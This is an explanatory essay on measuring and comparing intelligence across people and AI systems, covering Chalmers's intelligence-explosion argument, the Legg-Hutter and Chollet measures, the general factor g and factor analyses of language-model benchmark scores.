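In a section of his paper called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", Chalmers avoids the dispute about whether intelligence is one thing by replacing intelligence with two cognitive capacities, each specific enough to compare between systems. The first, G, is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with even more. The second, H, is something we care about.

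He suggests programming ability for G and some specific kind of reasoning for H. Suppose we can write programs that program better than we do, that these can write still better ones in turn, and that better programmers also tend to reason better. Then both abilities will eventually go far beyond the human level, unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it.

To make this precise, Chalmers gives each system a positive number for each capacity, with a higher number for a system that has more of it. G can then track H in either of two ways:

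- Strict tracking means that H rises at least in proportion to G. For any two systems a and b, if G(a) > G(b), then H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
- Loose tracking means that enough G guarantees any level of H, however high. For every level y there is a level x that some systems exceed, such that if G(a) > x, then H(a) > y.

The table shows three invented ways in which a reasoning ability might depend on programming ability.

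| Programming ability, G | Strict tracking: H = G/2 | Loose but not strict: H = 10 log₁₀ G | No tracking: H = 100G/(G + 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 30 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 99.9 |

In the third column, reasoning improves by only ten points for every tenfold improvement in programming, but it eventually passes any given level. In the last column, it also keeps improving but never reaches 100.

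Chalmers also needs a measure of how good a system is at creating other systems, so he defines G′(x) as the highest value of G that system x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can create a system with more G than we have and if G strictly tracks G′ in that system and its successors, relative to our own level. The second condition is the proportionality thesis again, applied to a single capacity.

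Suppose people score 100 at programming and can write a program that scores 120. That program is 1.2 times as good as we are, so by strict tracking, the best program it can write is at least 1.2 times as good as the best we can write, and scores at least 144. Scores keep rising at least as fast as in the earlier series with steady 20% gains, so programming improves a hundredfold within 26 generations. If G tracks H only loosely, H may take longer to improve. For example, if a hundredfold improvement in reasoning required a thousandfold improvement in programming, 38 generations would be enough.

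A critic who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that G was an unspecified quantity, linked to unspecified capacities by an unspecified mathematical function. The published paper partly answers this by defining its terms and proposing programming ability as G, but it doesn't say how to measure programming ability numerically, which the argument requires.

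The basic definition requires only that the numbers put systems in the right order. In the earlier series of machines, the gains halve each time, so the scores level off 21% above the start. If we relabel those machines 100, 120, 144 and so on, their order doesn't change, but the capacity now meets the definition of self-amplification. To rule this out, the size of each number has to correspond to how much of the capacity a system has. Chalmers mentions this in brackets as a possible extra requirement, but without it "arbitrarily high values of G" could describe machines that hardly improve.

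We don't need G if we only want to know whether machines will surpass people at H. We can compare machines with people directly at a task such as diagnosing disease, without assuming that any ability amplifies itself or that one system is 1.2 times as good as another. Kelly could object that diagnosis has several dimensions too, since one doctor may be better with children and another with rare diseases. But an evaluator can choose a narrower capacity or look at results for a particular group of patients. The prediction that machines will surpass us can then be a list of claims this specific, each with a clear meaning even if "intelligence" has none.

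### Whether other abilities would follow

The argument from G to H faces what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. A machine might become a much better programmer without becoming better at anything else that interests us, such as solving scientific or social problems, waging war or making peace. Chalmers considers it an open question how strongly these abilities correlate. Even if they correlate in people, they need not in machines. He suggests that intelligence, depending on how we measure it, may correlate well with the ability to calculate and less well with wisdom.

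Chalmers gives two reasons why the obstacle may be smaller than it looks. First, the abilities have to go together in only one type of system that we can build, because a series of systems of that type would be enough. Second, G only has to track H′, the capacity to create systems that have H, rather than H itself. For example, we have little reason to expect better designers to be happier, but they could more plausibly create happier systems. Similarly, a programmer who speaks only one language may be able to build an excellent translation program.

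The second reason is persuasive when designers can tell whether they have succeeded. The makers of AlphaGo could build a player much better than themselves partly because the rules of Go determine who has won. Someone building a good peace negotiator may have to wait years to find out whether a treaty holds, and better programming will not shorten that wait. The correlation obstacle is therefore likely to be more serious for abilities whose results are disputed or slow to appear.

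Chalmers suspects that enough abilities will improve together for any intelligence explosion to be interesting. He thinks the more likely obstacle to an explosion is that people or machines will choose not to create more capable systems. Both factors affect how many tasks a machine would eventually do better than a person, but not whether we can compare the two at a given task.

### Choosing a comparison for a purpose

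Which abilities count in a comparison, and how much, depends partly on its purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, ask what will happen when machines are superhuman at scientific discovery, technological development, social manipulation and strategic planning. That question would be just as important if the machines were worse than most people at running a kitchen.

In science, the best result often matters more than the average one. A machine that can find an effective drug is valuable even if it can't write a readable paper about it, because a person can write the paper. Its weaknesses matter mainly when they hold back the research. For example, if it can't recognise which hypotheses are worth testing, its skill at running experiments may be of limited use.

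Employers need to compare machines with people separately for each job. A machine that scores 95 for recalling facts, 80 for translating and 20 for running a kitchen might replace a translator, but it would be a poor head chef. A machine's weakness at one essential task can be enough to keep a person employed, even if the machine is better at everything else in the job. Employers also care about the machine's cost, which isn't a dimension of intelligence.

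In a conflict, each side can look for the other's weaknesses. A machine that is brilliant at planning but easy to deceive may lose to opponents with a lower average score but no comparable weakness. But a large enough advantage in weapons or strategy can make most other abilities irrelevant. Ayumu's skill with numerals, for example, doesn't protect chimpanzees from people. Russell is mostly concerned with how machines would compare with people in a conflict, where the relevant human standard is usually an organised group.

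Specifying a purpose doesn't settle every comparison. Someone who wants a single assistant to look up facts, translate and run a kitchen may have no good reason to prefer one weighting of these tasks to another, so Kelly's objection still applies to comparing the person with the original machine. As Russell accepts, it also applies to comparing AlphaGo with the Google search engine. Many comparisons between people and today's AI systems, with their uneven abilities, may face the same problem.

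Even when the ranking is clear, the size of the difference may not be. The machine that scores 95, 80 and 92 outscores the person under every weighting, but its lead is 19 points if the tasks are weighted equally and little more than two if running a kitchen gets nearly all the weight. Nobody can say how much more intelligent the machine is without choosing the weights and deciding what a point is worth on each task.

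## Attempts at a universal measure of intelligence

Weights chosen for one purpose, such as hiring a translator, don't give a score that holds for every purpose. A few researchers have tried to define a universal score mathematically, so that they could compare any two agents without relying on what people value. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists and computer scientists and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition as an equation.

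### The Legg-Hutter measure

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, so a designer can set almost any goal by deciding what earns a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent is at the bottom of a playground slide. It can rest, which earns a small reward, or climb, which earns nothing until it slides down and receives a much larger one. An agent that looks only one step ahead will rest instead of climbing.

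An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, described by the probability that it takes each action after any given history.
- μ (mu) is an environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward after any given history.
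- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some chosen computer, the reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, meaning one that can run any program.
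- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Complexity in this sense is different from size. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, but the shortest program that prints a long random string is usually about as long as the string.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not count them all equally. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward people for using this principle. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, so 10 is the better answer only if one prefers the simpler rule.

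Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it switches between them. The second is the slide and the third is chess. One agent is a simple learner that keeps track of which actions have earned rewards, and the other is a chess program. The numbers are invented, and real environments would be far more complex.

| | Switching buttons | Slide | Chess | Score |
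|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity in bits | 1 | 2 | 4 | |
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | |
| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.556 |
| Chess program | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.131 |

The learner scores 0.8/2 + 0.6/4 + 0.1/16, or about 0.56, and wins easily despite playing chess very badly. Legg and Hutter likewise place Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue fails to exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

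### A score for every agent

If everyone accepted this measure, Kelly's objection would fail, because every agent would have a score between 0 and 1, and "smarter than humans" would mean scoring higher than a human.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score, but no computer can run it exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and starts by giving simpler ones more probability. It revises these probabilities as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No agent has a better weighted average across environments, though others can do better in particular ones. AIXI's top score is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the equations for AIXI.

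The ceiling also limits how large an intelligence explosion could be on this scale. Since even AIXI scores less than 1, a machine could be a hundred times as intelligent as a person only if the person scored below 0.01. Nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but wonder whether some learning algorithms might do about as well overall, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

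In Google DeepMind's 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the measure to justify treating machine intelligence as a continuum. They place AGI on this continuum, superintelligence well above it, and AIXI at the upper end. They argue that they therefore don't need exact thresholds for AGI and superintelligence, as long as the two differ greatly in score. They add that their use of the score "is not literal", and that the abilities of real systems may be jagged even if the ideal measure rises smoothly with computing power.

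The measure supports this argument less than it may seem to, because any weighted score ranks all systems on one scale, even a score that counts only chess. The argument still needs a reason to prefer this scale to the others, and in practice Genewein and colleagues define AGI and superintelligence by comparison with people on human tasks.

### Why nobody can compute the score

No program can compute the complexity of every environment. Finding a program that describes an environment shows that the environment's complexity is at most that program's length, but proving that no shorter program describes it would require knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs may run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do.

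Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. They check for many and accept that they may have missed one. Similarly, an evaluator could generate a large sample of environments, test an agent in each and weight each result by the length of that environment's program. Legg and Veness tried to turn the definition into something researchers can calculate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

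In the C-Test, an earlier related test by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, people or machines continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. The difficulty of each sequence is graded by a computable version of complexity that also counts a program's running time. But the test measures only the ability to spot patterns, because the answers don't affect later questions.

The reply is reasonable, because people can often estimate a quantity they cannot calculate exactly. But an estimate is useful only if there is a definite quantity to estimate, and the Legg-Hutter score is not definite until someone chooses the reference machine.

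### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Any universal machine can run the programs of any other if it first reads a translation program of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits. But the weights depend exponentially on complexity, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

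In the example with three environments, a very small change to the reference machine is enough. Suppose a new reference machine has chess built in. If a program starts with a 1, the machine sets up a game of chess. If it starts with a 0, the machine runs the rest as the old machine would. The new machine is still universal, and anything the old machine could do needs a program at most one bit longer.

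| | Switching buttons | Slide | Chess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity in bits | 2 | 3 | 1 | |
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | |
| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Chess program | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.488 |

The chess program is now ahead, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter worked out how large the effect can be without that restriction and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

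In one proof, Leike and Hutter take a version of AIXI that is ideal for one reference machine and note its first action. They then describe an environment in which that action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. A second reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight. Under that machine, this version of AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum.

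AIXI can also go wrong if its starting assumptions come from a badly chosen reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct one that makes AIXI treat zero reward forever as almost certain if it departs from some arbitrary routine. As long as the routine yields reasonably high reward, AIXI never tries anything else, so it never gets evidence against this assumption. A system that only makes predictions is less vulnerable, because it sees the correct answer whatever it predicted, and changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of errors.

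These machines are deliberately perverse, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Their results don't show that sensible reference machines give very different measures. But nobody has found a satisfactory rule for deciding which machines are natural, which is needed to exclude the perverse ones. One proposal was to favour machines that other machines can simulate with short programs, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another is to require short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but this doesn't settle which machine should be the standard.

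Dominance can't replace the weights here. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If agent B does better than agent A in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. One can then describe an environment that leads both agents to that point, rewards A's choice forever and gives nothing for any other. A does better there, so B doesn't dominate it. A machine can therefore dominate people only over a restricted list of tasks, however capable it becomes.

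### Whether the average covers the tasks people care about

Even with an agreed reference machine, the measure gives very little weight to most of what people do. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰¹, and describing a realistic hospital or law firm would surely take far more. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

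A machine could therefore outscore a person by being slightly better at tiny puzzles, even if it were worse at every human job. Legg and Hutter would answer that an agent with a very high score must do reasonably well in many complex environments. That may be true near the top of the scale, but it doesn't help compare two agents with similar scores.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is advice about which hypotheses to believe, and someone can follow it without agreeing that success in a simple world matters more than success in a complicated one. Legg and Hutter connect the two by arguing that a test should, on average, reward agents that use the razor correctly. This is a reason to give simple environments more weight, but it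 hardly requires halving the weight for each additional bit of complexity.

Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, though. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that all algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't count all environments equally. But then one agent can be generally better than another only because of the unequal weights.

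Genewein and colleagues accept that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems that people want to use in the actual world. They suggest limiting the average to tasks of "current and future human interest", or giving such tasks more weight without excluding the rest. An evaluator could add this weight by choosing a different reference machine, just as building in chess raised the weight of chess. The choice of machine would then reflect the evaluator's view of which tasks matter.

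### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) rejects a single absolute scale and measures something other than performance. He argues that high skill at chess is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. It is stronger evidence of a person's intelligence, because people have to learn chess with abilities that also work elsewhere.

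Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some averaging over possible courses of training, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the system has to go beyond what it practised. Prior knowledge is the useful information it starts with, and experience is the useful new information it receives in training. The system's intelligence is the average contribution of the tasks in a chosen range.

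Suppose two systems learn a task to the same level, and the value and skill are both 1. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and each system starts with prior knowledge of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.8, the first scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. By this measure, the first system is twice as intelligent because it needed less experience to reach the same skill.

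Chollet sets three conditions for a fair comparison between a person and a machine:

- Both must be able to learn all the tasks in the comparison.
- The evaluator must fix a level of skill that both can reach.
- Both should start with similar prior knowledge, since nobody can measure such knowledge precisely.

The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach the fixed level. To apply this idea, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of how to transform one grid into another, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet thinks people have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist. They are also all different, so practice should help little.

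The conditions make the comparison fairer but also narrower. They exclude abilities that people can't reach, such as designing drugs that no person could ever design. A machine that needs a million practice games to play as well as a person does after a thousand is less intelligent on this measure, even if it later becomes unbeatable. Chollet allows that machines could exceed human intelligence by learning more efficiently or over a broader range of tasks. But most people who worry about superintelligence are concerned with what a machine can do, however much training it needed.

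Chollet's formula also depends on a reference machine, because he measures information by the length of programs. The dependence is usually milder than in the Legg-Hutter measure because he divides one length by another. A hundred extra bits hardly affect the result for a program of a million bits, but they would change a Legg-Hutter weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. His formula still weights each task by a value, which he calls subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to people.

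### Letting environments vote

Alexander compares two agents, A and B, without giving them scores. He treats each environment as a voter in an election between three candidates: A is more intelligent, B is more intelligent, or they are equally intelligent. An environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it. The size of the difference in reward doesn't count, because anyone could describe an otherwise identical environment that gives rewards 10,000 times as large.

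The difficulty is how to count infinitely many votes. Alexander wants a method that respects unanimous votes and compares two candidates without considering how voters rank a third. With finitely many voters and at least three candidates, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that only a dictatorship, in which one voter decides everything, can meet such conditions. In the example with three environments, one environment would be the dictator, and the learner would win unless that environment was chess.

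When infinitely many environments vote, other methods exist. Each corresponds to an ultrafilter, which is a list of the groups of environments that are big enough to win. If a group is on the list, so is every larger group that contains it. If two groups are on the list, so is their overlap. For every group, the list includes either that group or the group of all other environments, but not both. These rules guarantee that any two agents are either ranked or tied, and that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

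There are many ultrafilters and many collections of environments, so Alexander gets many comparators, which can rank the same two agents differently. He regards this as an advantage, since different comparators may capture different types of intelligence. He also proves some general results. For example, suppose a team uses its first observation to decide which of its two members will act. If each member is more intelligent than the corresponding member of another such team, the first team is more intelligent too.

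Logicians have proved that ultrafilters without a dictator exist but cannot be written down explicitly, so nobody can use these comparators to test real systems. Alexander adds that his definition suits fixed, deterministic programs and is not really appropriate for people. Disagreement between comparators can also be extreme. Leike and Hutter's proof shows how to describe an environment that favours either one of two agents that act differently, so filling an electorate with such environments could make either agent win.

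### Whether the choice of weights has gone away

Critics say there is no single correct weighting, and none of these proposals provides one. Legg and Hutter replace the choice of weights with the choice of a reference machine, Chollet leaves the weights to the evaluator, and Alexander makes them depend on the choice of electorate. The proposals mostly restate the critics' objection in formal terms.

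Attempts at a universal measure count against the stronger claim that comparing different kinds of intelligence is meaningless, because "more intelligent according to this reference machine" has an exact meaning even if nobody can calculate the scores.

The formal version also shows how unusual a choice of machine must be to change the result. In the example, the learner leads the chess program by 0.7 at switching buttons and 0.5 on the slide, and trails it by 0.8 at chess. The chess program can win only if chess has more than 38% of the total weight, compared with about 8% on the original machine. In any ordinary programming language, the rules of chess take longer to write than the rule for the buttons, so evaluators who choose among such languages should agree that the learner is ahead.

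Agreement is much less likely when a person who runs a kitchen well is compared with a machine that is better at translating. Nobody knows whether a kitchen or a translation agency has the shorter description, and it is hard to see why that should decide whether the person or the machine is more intelligent.

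## Whether abilities rise together

Someone still has to choose the weights in the universal measures, but the choice matters less when abilities rise together. If people who translate well usually also recall facts well and run a good kitchen, evaluators who weight these abilities very differently will rank people in much the same order, and "more intelligent" will be a useful summary. If the abilities are independent, a high overall score predicts how well someone will do at any one of them much less reliably.

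Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when there is no linear relationship between them. Suppose that one evaluator gives three abilities weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If scores for the three abilities are equally spread out and every pair has a correlation of r, the correlation between the two evaluators' overall scores is:

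(0.18 + 0.82r) / (0.54 + 0.46r)

For independent abilities, this figure is 0.33, so the evaluators often disagree. If r is 0.73, which is typical of tests of AI models, the figure is 0.89 and they mostly agree. They may still disagree about a particular pair, such as a person and the earlier machine that translated well but ran a kitchen badly.

### Intelligence compared with physical strength

The blogger Scott Alexander defends the word "intelligence" by comparing it with "strength" in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing and wrestling, and has a better grip. One word is enough because someone who is better at one of these is nearly always better at the others. The word doesn't settle whether Tyson is stronger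 than Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might lift more and still lose a fight. Similarly, nobody can say whether Einstein was more intelligent than Beethoven, but he was clearly more intelligent than a toddler.

This defence could turn out to be wrong. Alexander accepts that people could fairly abandon the word "strength" if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win fights. He reports a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical sections of the SAT, an American university admissions test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands. But both pairs consist of rather similar tasks, so a correlation between skill at algebra and skill at calming a nervous cook would be better evidence.

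Alexander extends the comparison to machines. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3 on both sections of the SAT, and he attributes such gains to larger networks and more training data. He expects a large enough network to be smarter than people in many ways, though perhaps not all.

One objection is that human abilities correlate partly because nearly everyone has the same basic capacities, including sight, long-term memory, language and control of their hands. AI systems don't have to share any of these. A language model might get top marks in a written exam on football but be unable to kick a ball, while a trained monkey might do the reverse. There is no good answer to whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car. The objection is somewhat weaker now that developers build single models that handle text, images and software tools, but abilities that correlate in people still may not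 correlate in machines.

### The general factor in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed at the start of the twentieth century that a single variable lies behind people's scores on different mental tests. Psychologists call it the general factor, or g. Jensen (1986), in *g*, describes it as a reflection of an observed fact, which is that all mental tests correlate positively with each other. In the simplest version of the theory, a person's score on test i is:

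scoreᵢ = λᵢ × g + sᵢ

Here λᵢ is the test's loading, which measures how much the test depends on the general factor, and sᵢ covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If all the variables have the same spread, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance (how much people's scores differ) that the general factor accounts for, which is 64% for the first test and 49% for the second.

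Larger data sets refuted this simple version, because some tests correlate more than their loadings predict. Psychologists now add lesser factors to explain the remaining correlations. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that the general factor typically describes between a quarter and two thirds of the variance in real intelligence tests, and often about a third.

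Shalizi argues that such figures are no evidence of a single underlying ability. If every test correlates positively with every other, algebra guarantees a general factor on which they all load positively. Even when Shalizi had a computer generate a thousand random patterns of positive correlation between five imaginary tests, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average.

His second simulation adapts a model that Godfrey Thomson devised in the 1910s. Shalizi gave 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 abilities each, all completely independent. He then made up 11 tests and calculated each score by adding together between 232 and 882 of the abilities, plus a little noise. The scores correlated only because different tests drew on some of the same abilities. Factor analysis, the standard method for finding such factors, nevertheless produced a general factor that described 48% of the variance,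 and a statistical check gave no sign that there was more than one. (This was a lucky run. Over a thousand repeats, the average was 29%.)

Shalizi compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may show the right time but gives no evidence of the time. He therefore allows that a single underlying ability might exist. The blogger Dalliard replies in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that Shalizi misstates several key facts and omits the best evidence for general ability.

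Even if Shalizi is right, "more intelligent" can still be a useful summary, because someone in his imaginary population who does well on one test will probably do well on the others, whatever the reason. The reason matters for predicting the effect of a change. If all the tests depend on a single ability, improving it will raise every score, but in Thomson's model, improving a few abilities raises only the scores that depend on them.

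The general factor also describes differences between people, so it leaves out whatever they have in common. If everyone could recognise a cup equally well, recognising cups would contribute nothing to the factor, although a machine that couldn't recognise them would be at a serious disadvantage. A strong general factor among people is therefore a poor guide to how people compare with machines.

### Factor analyses of AI models

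Researchers have applied the same methods to AI models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark, or standard set of test questions, as a mental test. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023; published in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024) found a general factor in a much larger sample of models.

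Four more recent analyses also found one dominant dimension: Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Some used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance.

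| | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Factor analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Factor analysis | General factor, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores, on benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal component analysis | First component has about half the variance |
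| Kearns | A large sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking | Factor analysis | One factor has 72% of the common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor has 75% of the total variance |
| Zhu | 96 versions of models, 12 benchmarks | Both | First component has 79.4% of the total variance, and first of three factors has 74.5% of the common variance |

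The percentages are not all comparable. Common variance excludes variance specific to a single test, so 72% of the common variance is less than 72% of the total. The number of factors found depends on the rule for when to stop looking for more. Zhu notes that Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors in a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

Shalizi's point about algebra applies here too. If every pair of n tests has a correlation of r, the first principal component has the following share of the variance:

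(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average correlation between Zhu's 12 benchmarks is 0.79. With that average, the formula gives 81% for the first component, close to the 79.4% Zhu found. The match is only approximate because Zhu's average uses the models' ranks. The large first component therefore adds little information beyond the strong correlation between the benchmarks.

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks in the same category (0.79). Evaluators who weight abilities very differently should therefore rank most of these models in a similar order.

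Zhu also tested how much a single score misses. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require an AI agent to take many steps, and Zhu tried to predict the models' scores on each from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. That improvement held under the prediction methods that worked best but reversed under some others.

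### Epoch AI's common scale

A single scale for AI models has to cope with missing scores, since developers rarely test old and new models on the same benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the model's capability.
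- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α_b is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps every score between 0% and 100%.

They estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimate was 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts a score of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

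The formula implies that a model with higher capability will do better on every benchmark, as long as the slopes are positive. If it fitted perfectly, any two models would either tie on every benchmark or one would beat the other on all of them, so the weights wouldn't matter. The better the formula fits, the less the weights should matter. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

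The single number also predicts the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time people need for it. Ho and colleagues did not use task length to calculate the number, but it accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length.

Some models consistently depart from the predictions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities, but say they used one for simplicity.

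Epoch AI now publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it describes as a "general capability" scale. As with the scales for intelligence explosions, the sizes of the gaps between scores depend on choices its makers made. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

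### Ability, size or shared training

The general factor among AI models may measure something simpler than intelligence. Kearns argues that it appears to stand in for a model's size, meaning its number of parameters, or adjustable values. Zhu reports that when Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's size from its actual score, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated with size at about 0.6.

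Developers mostly keep the size of their latest models secret, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, and Zhu can't rule out that there was no drop.

Comparing models with a wide range of release dates can produce correlations, just as comparing children with a wide range of ages can. Among children aged three to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. Among children of exactly ten, the correlation would be much weaker. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. But some correlations remain after the adjustments, so neither size nor date seems to explain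 everything.

A factor that correlates with model size could still be intelligence, because size may be a cause of general ability. Larger networks and more data plausibly make models better at many tasks. Astral Codex Ten suggests that differences in intelligence between species depend largely on how many neurons they have, but few people would conclude that chimpanzees are not really smarter than frogs.

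It is hard to tell whether abilities improve together by themselves or because developers work on all of them at once, since benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, every ability requires separate work, which developers do because customers want models that can do many things.

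Similarly, in his comparison with strength, Alexander says that people with strong arms tend to have strong legs partly because athletes train both.

AlphaGo fits the contingent world, because its skill at Go was no use for anything else. Early language models fit the deep world better, since learning to predict the next word of ordinary web text made them good at many tasks that had previously needed specialised programs. For more recent models, Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent world in the second principal component of its data. Claude models scored high on this component, which gave positive weight to tasks for AI agents and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. If general ability determined performance on every task, Anthropic's work on coding agents should have made its models equally exceptional at mathematics. The evidence is weak because the component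 was barely distinguishable from noise.

A better test would be a benchmark for an unusual ability that developers had not trained for. If scores on it still rose with scores on other benchmarks, the deep explanation would be much more plausible. Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't easily design such a test because they don't know what the training data contained.

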